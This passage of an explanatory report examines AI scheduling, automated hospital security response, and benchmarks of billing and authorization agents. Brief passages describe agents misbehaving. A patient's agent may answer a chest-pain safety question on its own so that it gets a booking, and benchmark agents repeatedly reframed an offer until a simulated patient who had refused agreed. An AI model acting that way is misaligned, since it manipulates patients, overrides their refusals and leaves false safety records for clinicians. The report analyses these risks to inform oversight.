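Removing data such as zip code and employment still left a racial gap in waiting, because a patient's past no-shows also correlate with race. The last method worked best and kept the accurate predictions. It probably reduced efficiency so little because many schedules are almost equally efficient, and the standard objective does not favor those that spread the waiting more evenly.

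These waits are calculations from one clinic's records, so another clinic's gap could be larger or smaller. A clinic can measure its own gap by comparing how long patients in each group wait past their appointment time. In Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, recommends checking other traits, such as sex, in the same way. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* made a similar comparison using the records of 42,795 patients at the SickKids children's hospital, and found that both missed visits and waits of more than an hour varied with family income. That fits the mechanism, but it doesn't show that double-booking caused the waits.

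Some clinics will not want to use race in scheduling, and discrimination law may limit its use. They could instead promise every patient a maximum wait, as *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) proposes. This protects each patient regardless of group, but it severely restricts double-booking. In the example above, any guarantee shorter than 30 minutes would prevent the clinic from booking two patients into the same slot.

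### Using the prediction to help patients attend

Double-booking also depends on accurate predictions. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Epic's model, which more than 142 organizations use, against what happened to 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas, where 23 percent of appointments ended in a no-show. Given one patient who missed the visit and one who didn't, the model assigned a higher risk to the one who missed it only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

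The model also exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. Those it rated as high risk came more often than predicted, and those it rated as low risk came less often. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, a predicted no-show risk of 40 percent would actually be closer to 30 percent. Two such patients booked into the same slot would both come 49 percent of the time, not 36 percent. For Black patients as a group, the model instead predicted about 14 percent fewer no-shows than occurred. Epic has a second version, so hospitals may now have a better model, but a clinic should test whichever version it has on its own patients before double-booking anyone.

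The same weak model can be useful for deciding whom to phone. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized trial in which MetroHealth in Cleveland used Epic's predictions this way. All patients got the standard automated reminders, and some of those at high risk of missing their appointments also got a call from a person. Attendance improved, especially among Black patients, according to Case Western Reserve University (2023). Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the clinic kept making the calls after the trial.

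*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* describes a trial in which the calls reduced no-shows most in the quarter of patients with the highest risk, and raised completed visits most among Black patients. The results imply about 19,000 more completed visits per million new appointments, a modest gain from an inexpensive measure. The improvement held for six months after the health system extended the calls to more than 244,000 high-risk patients.

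A wrong prediction does more harm when a clinic uses it to double-book than when it uses it to send reminders. An unnecessary reminder wastes a phone call, but a patient wrongly expected to miss a double-booked appointment may wait half an hour when she arrives. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* therefore recommends using risk scores to offer reminders, transport and flexible times, and warns against using them to restrict access. A clinic that still has too many empty slots after offering this help has a better case for double-booking, and will need to do less of it.

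### Releasing operating room time

An empty operating room wastes more than an empty clinic slot because nurses, an anesthesiologist and expensive equipment sit idle. Hospitals usually give surgeons or departments regular blocks of time, such as every Tuesday from 7:30 to 3:30, and let their offices fill them. A surgeon who is on vacation or has too few patients that week leaves block time unused.

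The traditional remedy is a fixed rule, such as automatically returning any time still free seven days ahead to a common pool. But a week is often too short for another surgeon to prepare a patient.

Newer software from specialist vendors such as LeanTaaS and Qventus is designed to find the unused time earlier. It uses the surgeon's past bookings, the cases already in the block, how long similar operations took and which other surgeons want time. A predictive model estimates the chance that the block's owner will fill the gap. If the chance is low, the software sends the surgeon's office a request to give up the time and offers it to others. If the office has to agree first, the software is acting after approval. If the hospital lets the software take the time when nobody replies by a deadline, it acts without routine review, and this affects the surgeons who are too busy to answer.

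Suppose a surgeon has an unfilled three-hour gap in three weeks' time. If the hospital releases it today, there is an 80 percent chance that another surgeon will use it. If the hospital waits until the final week and the original surgeon still hasn't filled it, that chance falls to 40 percent. If the original surgeon has a 50 percent chance of filling the gap, waiting gives a 70 percent chance that somebody operates (50 percent, plus 40 percent of the other 50), so releasing it now is better. The two choices are equal when the original surgeon's chance is two thirds, so software that maximizes use of the room should release the time whenever the chance is lower.

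This rule treats all operations alike. When the program releases a gap that the owner had a 50 percent chance of filling, half the time one of the owner's patients will need another date. That delay matters little for a routine hernia repair. But a cancer surgeon often books cases only two weeks ahead, and they can't wait long. Her block looks underused until then, but is full on the day. A program that scores only hours in use will keep taking time from her and giving it to surgeons whose patients book months ahead. The hospital can avoid this by exempting such blocks from early release, or by giving urgent cases more weight in the score.

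Hospitals should also check the software's estimates of how long operations last. If it allows 90 minutes for operations that usually take 110, the schedule looks fuller, but the last patient of the day may go home without an operation after fasting since midnight. A hospital should track same-day cancellations, overtime and the wait for urgent surgery alongside the share of hours in use. If a vendor credits its software with extra operations, the hospital should compare the increase with the trend in rooms that didn't use it, since adding surgeons or staff would also produce more operations.

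### When the caller is also an AI agent

So far the software has belonged to hospitals, but patients are starting to get their own agents, which can phone a clinic or click through its portal. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, says health systems must block these agents or build their own. Amazon sells booking agents to hospitals and may end up supplying patients too. Will Kimbrough of Amazon Health Services told the November conference that he wants to build agents that patients carry with them and use to find their way through the health system.

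Hospitals have sensible reasons to block patients' agents. An agent that logs in with a patient's password can see her whole record, and the hospital can't tell what the agent's maker does with the data. Agents also make it very easy to hold several appointments and drop all but one. If 100 patients each hold three slots and release two of them the day before, 200 slots reopen with hardly any time to fill them. A no-show model trained on people's habits will have had no examples of this pattern.

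Blocking is hard to enforce, though, because a voice agent may sound like a person and a computer-use agent works through the same screens as a patient. It would also hurt some of the patients who have the most to gain from using an agent, such as those who can't see the portal, speak little English or can't spend 20 minutes on hold at work. Building an agent for patients, as Safdar suggests, gives the hospital more control over the data. But the hospital has no reason to make that agent book patients at another hospital that could see them sooner.

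Hospitals could also let outside agents use a separate channel with limited permissions. The agent would identify itself as software and prove that the patient had authorized it. It could see free slots but not the medical record, and it could hold only one slot per type of visit. The hospital would text the patient to confirm before any booking or cancellation became final.

Questions about symptoms need a stricter rule. If the hospital's agent asks whether a patient has chest pain, the patient's agent may answer no without asking her, because that answer leads to a booking. The hospital would then have a record of a safety check that no person took part in. The hospital should put these questions to the patient herself, by text or phone, and hold the slot until she answers.

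## Security software that blocks, isolates and locks out

Booking, coding and billing stop when a hospital loses its network. Hospitals therefore run security software that looks for signs of an attack, and some let it respond without human approval. Within seconds it can remove an email, disable a staff account or disconnect a machine from the network. An attack it misses can disrupt the hospital for weeks, and if it responds wrongly, it can disconnect equipment that a patient needs.

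Automated response is older than language-model agents. Digital Health's *NHS trusts sign up to Darktrace threat-hunting software* (2018) describes English hospitals adopting automated response software the year after the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Much of this software still relies on predictive models and fixed rules, though vendors now also use language models to sort alerts.

### From suspicious activity to a blocked device

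The software first collects records of who logs in, which programs start and where each machine sends data. It can compare this activity with known attacks, or learn how each person and device usually behaves and flag anything different. Darktrace, a British security company, sells the second type. It might learn that certain doctors often download large imaging files, and flag a receptionist who downloads far more data than usual, according to Darktrace's *Artesia General Hospital*.

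Next, the software scores the activity. A single odd event rarely proves much, so many products combine related events, such as a login from a new country followed by an unfamiliar program running on the same computer. If the score passes a threshold, the software chooses a response.

| Response | What it does | What a mistake interrupts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine an email | Moves the message out of the inbox | A message from a laboratory, patient or payer |
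| Block traffic | Stops a machine from reaching certain addresses | The services at those addresses |
| Disable an account | Stops anyone from logging in with it | One person's work, or every program that shares the account |
| Isolate a device | Cuts the machine off from almost everything on the network | All the work that needs the network |

Microsoft has published a timeline of how its Defender software isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds after the first alerts and finished isolating it 26 seconds later. The computer could still reach Microsoft's security service, so analysts could investigate remotely. They could also end the isolation, which otherwise expires after a set time. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft was still previewing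 the function.

### Why hospitals let software act in seconds

Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until the organization pays, can spread faster than people can respond. Microsoft studied dozens of cases and concluded that analysts have less than 20 minutes to act once an attacker starts deploying ransomware, according to D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*. ReliaQuest, a security vendor, says attackers choose times such as 2 a.m. on a weekend, when fewer people are available to respond.

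Many hospitals have no security staff on duty outside office hours. Simpson (2022) writes in *Securing Patient Data at Cullman Regional Medical Center* that his Alabama hospital doesn't have enough IT staff to monitor all its network traffic constantly. Darktrace's *Milton Keynes University Hospital* describes an English hospital whose small security team lets the software act while the team is out of the office.

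ReliaQuest reports that an unnamed behavioral health provider with no overnight security staff now contains threats in about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2 hours and 47 minutes for the sector. The vendor is comparing its own customer with other organizations, so the figures don't show how much the software improved the provider's response. Requiring approval can be a problem for such a provider, because the software may act too late if the only person who can approve an isolation is asleep.

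Speed matters less when a hospital catches an intruder early. Attackers often spend days in a network before they deploy ransomware, so a person who investigates a suspicious login may stop them in time. A hospital could reasonably require staff to approve the software's actions during the day and let it act alone only when nobody is on duty.

### Why an infusion pump differs from an office computer

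If the software wrongly isolates a computer in the billing office, a biller loses some work and can probably move to another desk. If it isolates an imaging workstation, a radiologist may be unable to open the scan of a patient with a suspected stroke. An isolated infusion pump will usually keep delivering a drug at the rate already set, but it may stop receiving new orders and sending data to the nurses' station. Staff who don't know the pump is offline may rely on outdated information.

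Disabling an account can do even wider damage. ReliaQuest gives the example of a shared account that, if disabled, would lock clinicians out of medication dispensing at twelve facilities.

Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals, recommends a different response for each of three groups of devices. A hospital should isolate ventilators and pumps delivering critical drugs only with clinical approval. Isolating imaging systems also requires a clinician's approval, and staff should switch to a backup procedure immediately. The hospital can disconnect non-critical equipment at once. For the most critical devices, Censinet prefers dividing the network into small sections, so that a pump can exchange data only with the few systems it needs. This limits an intruder's reach without disconnecting the pump during an attack.

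Hospitals also have to plan for losing the use of the equipment. In guidance for the Food and Drug Administration, the nonprofit research organization MITRE (2022) covers borrowing replacement devices and sending patients to other hospitals.

A vendor's restrictions don't necessarily protect clinical equipment. Microsoft's automatic isolation covers only workstations that run its security software, Defender, so it doesn't affect most pumps. But an imaging workstation is often an ordinary Windows computer with specialized programs and screens, and Defender may isolate it like any other. The hospital has to identify these machines and exclude them itself.

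### What named hospitals report

The most detailed figures are for Artesia General Hospital in New Mexico, which uses Darktrace software that can isolate a single device or account. Darktrace says the software carried out more than 13,000 investigations there in six months and contained 1,141 "behaviors indicative of an attack", in 24.1 seconds on average. That is about 44 containments a week at a hospital with at most 1,000 employees, and Darktrace doesn't say how many involved a real attacker. The hospital's chief information officer says his staff no longer have to investigate false alarms by hand. This saves work, but it could also mean nobody notices a wrong containment unless the person affected complains.

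At Cullman, a clinic manager installed a new file transfer method that didn't encrypt data. Darktrace's software detected it the same day and responded automatically. The manager wasn't an attacker, but stopping the transfer probably protected patients' data. Such a response is hard to classify as right or wrong, so a hospital that counts false alarms should record harmful staff mistakes separately from attacks and normal work. In another case, the software detected a visitor running a snooping tool on the guest network, and staff removed the computer themselves.

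ITPro's *Darktrace AI’s Antigena helps stop ransomware attack at Dordogne GHT* reports that Darktrace's software contained a ransomware attack at a French group of 11 hospitals. Stopping ransomware is the main reason to let software act alone, so this case is more relevant evidence than a measured response time. But one success can't show how often the software interrupts normal work.

St. Luke's University Health Network, which has 15 campuses, uses Microsoft's software for a different task. Employees report suspicious emails, and Microsoft says an agent built on a language model reads each one to decide whether it is phishing, a message that tries to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening something harmful. The agent closes false alarms itself and passes real threats to analysts. Microsoft reports in *St. Luke’s saves nearly 200 hours monthly with AI-powered Security Copilot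 agents* (2025) that the agent has closed thousands of reports, and that staff came to trust it enough to stop checking every case.

The agent could dismiss a real attack. Suppose it closes 3,000 reports a month. If analysts recheck 300 at random and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, by the same calculation as in the coding audit. At that rate, employees would report 30 real phishing emails a month that nobody acted on. The 200 hours saved are St. Luke's own estimate, which Microsoft published without an error rate.

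Medical device security firms often start by listing what is on the network. Armis tested its software for three months at Princess Alexandra Hospital in England, where the IT department previously couldn't see the medical devices. The test involved tracking and investigating devices, not disconnecting them. Claroty says it connected its device list at South Tees, another English hospital group, to software that automatically controls network access. A hospital needs an accurate list before it can safely automate isolation, because it can't exempt a pump that it knows only as an unlabeled network address.

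Some hospitals hand the whole job to an outside firm. Sophos, which monitors 40,000 customers in all sectors, says AI closes 52 percent of its cases without human involvement, according to TechIntelPro. A hospital with such a contract should find out which closed cases, if any, a person rechecks, since its own staff may never see them.

### How many isolations are right

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 devices, and each day its security software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them. The software isolates every device it flags, so it isolates 20 healthy devices a day, or 140 a week. If there is also one real intrusion a week and the software catches it, only 1 of the 141 isolations (0.7 percent) is correct. The software judges 99.9 percent of healthy devices correctly each day, but nearly all its isolations are mistakes because real intrusions are rare.

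Microsoft says Defender isolates a device only when its confidence reaches a threshold set to maintain 99 percent precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 isolations are right. In this hospital, that would allow one wrong isolation about every two years. To meet that standard, the software could wrongly flag a healthy device only about once in 14 million daily checks, compared with once in 1,000 in the example. This is possible, since Defender combines several signs of an attack before it acts, but the 99 percent figure comes from the vendor and isn't specific to hospitals.

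Precision also depends on how often attacks happen. If a hospital has a tenth as many intrusions per device as Microsoft's average customer, and the software makes mistakes at the same rate, precision falls from 99 percent to about 91 percent. A hospital should also get the number of wrong isolations per 1,000 devices per month, which it can check against its own logs.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. ReliaQuest claims 99.4 percent accuracy for its agents. If only 1 alert in 200 is real, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.5 percent accurate but would stop no threats.

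Low precision can still be acceptable for office computers. If each wrong isolation costs $200 in lost work, 140 a week cost $28,000. ReliaQuest puts the average cost of a healthcare breach at $7.42 million. If 1 in 100 intrusions would have led to such a breach, stopping one intrusion a week saves $74,200 on average. The hospital saves money even though more than 99 percent of the isolations are wrong. The calculation doesn't apply to a ventilator or a pump, where one mistake could injure a patient. It also assumes employees will tolerate 140 interruptions a week without pressing the hospital to turn the software off.

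### Using exclusions, graded responses and expiry

The hospital can greatly reduce the damage by changing what happens after a flag. Suppose 3,000 of its 20,000 devices are medical, and the false flags fall evenly across all devices. The hospital makes three changes:

- It puts the medical devices on an exclusion list, so a person decides whether to isolate them.
- It uses a graded response for everything else. After one sign of an attack, the software blocks only the suspicious connection, and it isolates the device only if a second sign appears. A second sign accompanies 1 in 20 false flags and 9 in 10 real intrusions.
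- It makes each isolation expire after 2 hours. Previously, a wrongly isolated device stayed offline for 12 hours on average.

The table adds the changes one at a time and assumes that the weekly intrusion starts on a non-medical device.

| Setting | Wrong isolations a week | Share of isolations that are right | Hours devices are wrongly offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate every flagged device | 140 | 0.7% | 1,680 |
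| Exclude medical devices | 119 | 0.8% | 1,428 |
| Also require a second sign | 6 | 13% | 71 |
| Also expire after 2 hours | 6 | 13% | 12 |

The exclusion list hardly changes the totals, but it prevents the 21 mistakes a week that could hurt a patient directly. Someone now has to be available day and night to answer those 21 flags. If nobody does, an intruder on an excluded device stays connected. The list should be as short as safety allows and include computers clinicians depend on, such as the imaging workstations.

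Requiring a second sign before isolating a device prevents most of the mistakes, but the software now fails to isolate the device in one intrusion out of ten, or about five a year. In those cases it blocks one connection and staff have to do the rest. The second sign must also be independent of the first. If one software update makes a computer both start a new program and contact a new address, the two alerts have the same harmless cause. Microsoft also uses a graded response for critical machines, blocking specific traffic so they can keep working.

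A time limit on isolation shortens mistaken isolations but doesn't prevent them. It is also risky during a real attack, because the device reconnects whether or not anyone has examined it. The software should alert a person well before the time runs out and continue the isolation if signs of an attack persist. Someone on call also needs the authority to end an isolation early, and a nurse who needs the device at 3 a.m. has to know whom to phone. Microsoft says that in its version for smaller businesses, only a person with the Security Administrator role can release a device.

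False alarms also tend to come in clusters. If the radiology department updates 300 computers in one night, they may all behave unusually the next morning. A hospital can limit how many clinical computers the software isolates in an hour without a person's approval. This limit would also slow the response to fast-spreading ransomware, so it makes more sense for clinical computers than for office ones.

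### Record checks and weapons scanners

Hospitals also use software to find employees who look at patients' records without a good reason. Each time an employee opens a record, the software checks whether this fits the employee's job and current ward and the patient's appointments. It may flag a clerk who opens a neighbor's chart, or a nurse who looks up a colleague. Most flags will have innocent explanations, because nurses cover other wards and relatives of staff become patients. The software should therefore only suggest cases to a privacy officer, who checks whether the employee had a reason, as health privacy law requires. Locking a nurse out immediately could delay a patient's treatment. St. Luke's uses Microsoft agents to sort alerts about insider risk, which can include this kind of misuse, but Microsoft reports no results for them.

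Some hospitals use AI scanners to look for weapons at their entrances. One supplier, Evolv, has scanners in hospitals, stadiums and more than 800 schools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv falsely advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons and misled customers about how much AI improved on metal detectors. A proposed settlement in November 2024 barred Evolv from misrepresenting its product and let certain school customers cancel their contracts, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024). The right to cancel did not extend to hospitals. Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*, but a scanner can work fairly well and still miss weapons that its maker promised to find. A hospital should carry test items through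 the scanner at its own entrance and count both the weapons it misses and the harmless items that set it off. If 3,000 people enter each day and 5 percent trigger a false alarm, guards must do 150 needless searches a day and may start waving people through.

### A faulty security update in July 2024

A faulty update to security software can disable computers without any decision to isolate them. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC (just after midnight Eastern time), the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to help its software spot new threats, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was defective, and more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. The outage did not result from an AI decision, and the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike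 Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) told hospitals that it was not a cyberattack.

CrowdStrike had a program that checked updates before release, but a bug let a faulty update through. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it released the update partly because it trusted those checks and because earlier updates had worked.

A study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* later estimated the outage's effect on American hospitals. The researchers had been regularly testing whether hospitals' systems responded over the internet. On the day of the outage, they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). The disruptions affected 1,098 separate services. The researchers classed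 239 as patient-facing, such as imaging platforms and appointment-booking portals, and 169 as relevant to hospital operations, such as email and staff scheduling. Many services came back within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because the researchers hadn't confirmed with the hospitals that they used its software or that the systems that didn't respond were down. This is a fair objection to blaming any particular failure on CrowdStrike, but the company doesn't deny that its update disrupted hospitals, and several health systems confirmed interruptions at the time. The researchers said a system may fail to respond for other reasons. Their method also has trouble detecting cloud services and systems behind firewalls, and they scanned only hospitals that use Epic's records system. So 759, the number of hospitals where some service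 stopped responding, could be too high or too low, and it doesn't measure harm to patients.

The outage matters for AI because vendors update their agents and detection models in a similar way. A bad update to a detection model could make it flag thousands of healthy computers at once, and software with permission to isolate them would do so within minutes. CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages and give customers more control over them, according to a summary by Plushcap. A hospital can use such controls to update half the computers on each ward first and the rest later, so that a bad update leaves some working. The computers updated later lack protection against the newest threats for a few hours, which is usually an acceptable risk.

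### When the supplier or the agent is the weak point

A hospital can also lose a service when nothing is wrong on its own network. In February 2024, ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and payers. The company took its systems offline, and for weeks many hospitals couldn't use them to send claims or check patients' insurance, an outage the hospitals' own security software could not have prevented.

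Suppose a hospital collects $10 million a week and sends 70 percent of its claims through one company. A four-week interruption would delay about $28 million in payments, while wages and drug bills would still come due. The hospital can prepare by arranging a second route for claims and sending some through it every month to check that it works. It should also find out what its suppliers depend on, because two competing billing agents may use the same cloud service or language model. Having two vendors would then give less protection than it seems to.

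Billing and booking agents create another risk because an attacker who took over their accounts could open patients' records, submit claims or change appointments. The misuse might be hard to spot, since an agent normally works all night and handles far more records than a clerk. The security team should know which accounts belong to agents and what each one normally does, and the hospital should give each account only the access its task requires.

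The SANS Institute, a security training and research organization, has warned that under certain conditions an attacker could use Microsoft's automatic response against the accounts of a hospital or any other customer, CSO Online reports. In November 2026, Darktrace advised customers to limit what AI assistants can do when connected to its security tools, and to keep people overseeing any action that could cause disruption.

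Disabling an agent's account after someone misuses it also stops the agent's legitimate work. If a booking agent handles 2,000 calls a day, staff will have to answer those calls instead. The hospital should decide in advance who will take them, and which of the agent's recent bookings and claims staff must check before it resumes work.

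## Testing an agent before it goes live

Vendors seldom publish error rates, so a hospital has to find out for itself how often an agent makes mistakes before giving it access to live claims or calendars. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with known answers) from 2026 are a starting point for testing agents on authorizations and denied claims. The best agents failed most of the tasks in both. But scores vary so much with the software around the model that the benchmarks are more useful for learning how agents fail than for predicting how well a given product will work.

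### A simulated billing office

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated billing office. The researchers designed it at Stanford after watching staff do this work for more than 100 hours. It has a records system modeled on Epic's, the websites of two payers and a fax service, and all the patients are invented. Agents attempt 135 tasks: 60 prior authorizations, 60 denied claims, and 15 orders for durable medical equipment, such as feeding pumps.

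Each task has a list of checks, about 12.6 on average and 1,698 in all. The checks for an authorization might cover whether the agent found the diagnosis code, attached the right note and recorded the payer's confirmation number in the chart. Ordinary software scores 1,177 of the checks from the state of the simulated systems. A language model grades the other 521, which concern free text, and its grades matched those of human reviewers 93.3 percent of the time on a sample of 60. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check.

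Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (36.3 percent), using computer-use software from its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's equivalent software, passed the most checks (82.8 percent) but completed only 26.7 percent of the tasks.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Completed by Opus 4.6 | Completed by GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior authorization | 60 | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Denied claims and appeals | 60 | 25.0% | 18.3% |
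| Equipment orders | 15 | 73.3% | 60.0% |

Equipment orders were the easiest, probably because most follow one routine of collecting documents, faxing them to a supplier and writing a note. But the test included only 15 of these orders, so Opus's true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 45 to 92 percent. Denied claims are harder because the agent has to decide whether to correct the claim, appeal or write it off. About 72 percent of the denied-claim tasks include a check of clinical or operational judgment, compared with one of the 15 equipment orders.

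Bedi and colleagues read Opus's attempts and found three common failures. The agent often left the records system without a fact that the payer's form would later require, and it rarely went back for it. It avoided downloading and uploading files, even when a request needed an attachment. It also lost track of what it had read, because it could see only its recent steps and often failed to save key facts in the notes space the researchers had provided.

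Opus's trouble with files seems to come largely from the software around the model. It passed 49.3 percent of the checks on handling documents with the researchers' own software and 92.3 percent with Anthropic's. Better file handling won't fix the other failures, though. Even with Anthropic's software, Opus passed only 61.3 percent of the checks on clinical reasoning and 70.7 percent of those on final actions, such as submitting a form or choosing how to resolve a denial.

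### An order that should not go out

One task concerns a feeding pump for Sofia Garcia, an invented patient covered by Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program. The agent has to fax documents to the supplier, including a doctor's record of a face-to-face evaluation. The policy requires an evaluation from the past six months, but the record dates from April 2025 and the simulated date is February 25, 2026. The correct response is to fax nothing, leave the order open and write a note saying that the doctor must supply a new evaluation.

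Many agents can read the date but don't recognize that they should stop, according to *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026), an article from Stanford's own medical school. Some try to fax the incomplete paperwork. In a live system, the supplier might then deliver a pump that Medi-Cal won't pay for. An agent that stops without writing the note also fails the patient, who goes without a pump while nobody knows why.

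### Longer cases and repeated attempts

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on cases with more steps and more rules. The benchmark, also written CHI-Bench, comes from the AI company actAVA.ai, which announced it in May in a press release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). The agents use 87 software tools connected to 20 simulated applications instead of clicking through screens, and they can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures and medical policies. There are 75 tasks, 25 of each kind: authorization requests from the hospital's side, reviews of such requests from the payer's side, and care management, in which the agent contacts a patient and writes a care plan.

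The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and software, running each task three times. The best combination, again with Opus 4.6, completed 28.0 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It completed only 18.7 percent on all three attempts, which no other combination exceeded. On the hospital's authorization requests alone, GPT-5.5 led with 29.3 percent.

Chen and colleagues also gave two of the agents all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session, and success fell to 3.8 percent on average. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once, saved partial work in many of them and finished few. In the authorization sessions, neither agent submitted any requests, yet each passed two of the 25 tasks, or 8 percent. Presumably the right answer in those two was to submit nothing, so an agent could pass them without doing any work.

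In another experiment, one agent prepared authorization requests and a second agent reviewed them for the payer. The first agent had completed 30.4 percent of the 23 tasks when working alone. When both agents had to pass every check, they completed none, mostly because the payer's agent didn't finish the medical director's decision. That standard is strict, but the result is a poor sign for hospitals and payers that expect their agents to settle cases with each other.

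The researchers sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause. Errors of clinical or procedural judgment accounted for 35.4 percent, and in another 23.3 percent the agent never took a required final step. Invented facts caused only 0.8 percent, so a hospital that tests mainly for them would miss nearly all of these failures. In 337 attempts, the agent kept reframing the offer of a care program until a simulated patient who had refused said yes, and software that counts enrollments would record those attempts as successes.

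### Why errors cluster and how to use it

GPT-5.4 passed 82.8 percent of checks, and an average task has 12.6 checks. If its errors were independent, its chance of passing every check in an average task would be 0.828 to the power of 12.6, or about 9 percent. It completed 26.7 percent of tasks, so its errors must cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives an even larger gap. In the last row, the researchers' software gave Opus a text list of the buttons and fields on each page, which browsers produce for blind users' screen readers.

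| Agent | Checks passed | Tasks completed if errors were independent | Tasks actually completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, with OpenAI's software | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% |
| Opus 4.6, with Anthropic's software | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.6, with a text list of each page | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% |

Opus with Anthropic's software fails more checks than GPT-5.4 but completes more tasks, because its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. A buyer who compared only the share of checks passed would pick the wrong agent for unsupervised work.

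Part of the clustering may come from differences in task length. If half the tasks had 5 checks and half had 20, independent errors at GPT-5.4's rate would leave about 21 percent of tasks correct, well above 9 percent. The calculation shows that failures are concentrated in certain tasks, but not why. Those tasks might be long, need judgment or involve a particular payer.

If an agent's failures cluster in certain kinds of cases, and a hospital can identify those cases in advance, it can use the agent for the others. Suppose an agent would get 27 percent of 1,000 authorization requests right. If its failures were spread evenly, it would be useless for every kind of request. But suppose 250 of the requests are for routine scans that need no attachment, and the agent gets 92 percent of those right and only 5 percent of the rest. The hospital can then give the agent the scan requests and leave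 the other 750 to staff. The hospital would still have to catch 20 wrong scan requests, so it might narrow the group further.

The hospital has to define the group by something it knows before the agent starts, such as the payer, the procedure or the number of documents required. It also has to confirm the result on fresh cases, because a category can look safe by luck. Suppose the hospital sorts its test cases into 20 categories of five cases each, and the agent's true success rate is 50 percent in all of them. The agent then has a 47 percent chance of getting all five cases right in at least one category.

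### How much the setup changes the score

Working from screenshots, Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 percent of HealthAdminBench's tasks with the researchers' software and 36.3 percent with Anthropic's. With the researchers' software and the text list of each page, it completed 51.9 percent. It had the same sort of general guidance about the websites each time. A vendor can therefore change a product's error rate a great deal, for better or worse, by changing the software around the model, while truthfully telling customers that the model is the same.

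Detailed instructions help even more. According to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, agents complete more than 90 percent of tasks when given instructions written for each one. But these instructions include the decisions. In the feeding pump case, they tell the agent that the evaluation has expired and that it must not send the fax. So the result shows that agents can follow a procedure once someone else has made the hard decisions.

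Newer models have probably improved on the April scores, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic reports its own run of HealthAdminBench in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests). Steel.dev lists the scores as 51.9 percent for both Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8, 47.4 percent for Mythos Preview and 45.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that these scores are not directly comparable with the published ones, because it rebuilt the benchmark, gave the agents a file of instructions for each website and ran each model only once. Opus 4.8 also graded the free-text checks, including those on its own runs.

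Each model attempted each of the 135 tasks only once, so every score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, too large to reliably rank models this close together. Opus 4.6 had already scored the same 51.9 percent in Bedi and colleagues' best setup. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the newer models are better at this work.

Results on related tasks are more encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has no HealthAdminBench score in its healthcare section, but it reports 26.0 percent on a test of office workflows, up from 17.0 percent for Opus 4.8. There is still a gap between completing steps and completing whole tasks. On a set of legal assignments, Opus 5 met 93.7 percent of the criteria but completed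 only 23.6 percent of the assignments.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on 75 healthcare tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 57.3 percent. The tasks involve diagnosis, specimens, research and data management, so the models' scores are weak evidence of how well they handle billing. Nigam Shah, the senior researcher on HealthAdminBench, told Handler that reliable administrative agents are "within reach". That seems plausible given these trends, but a hospital buying a product today has to judge the version it will run.

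### The case that real products do better

Vendors can reasonably reply that a commercial product does a narrower job than a benchmark agent, that the vendor has tuned it for that job, and that staff handle what it can't finish. Beam, which sells agents to businesses in general, argues that reliability comes from the software layer that tracks context, checks outputs and recovers from failed steps. Opus's rise from 14.8 to 51.9 percent supports at least part of that argument.

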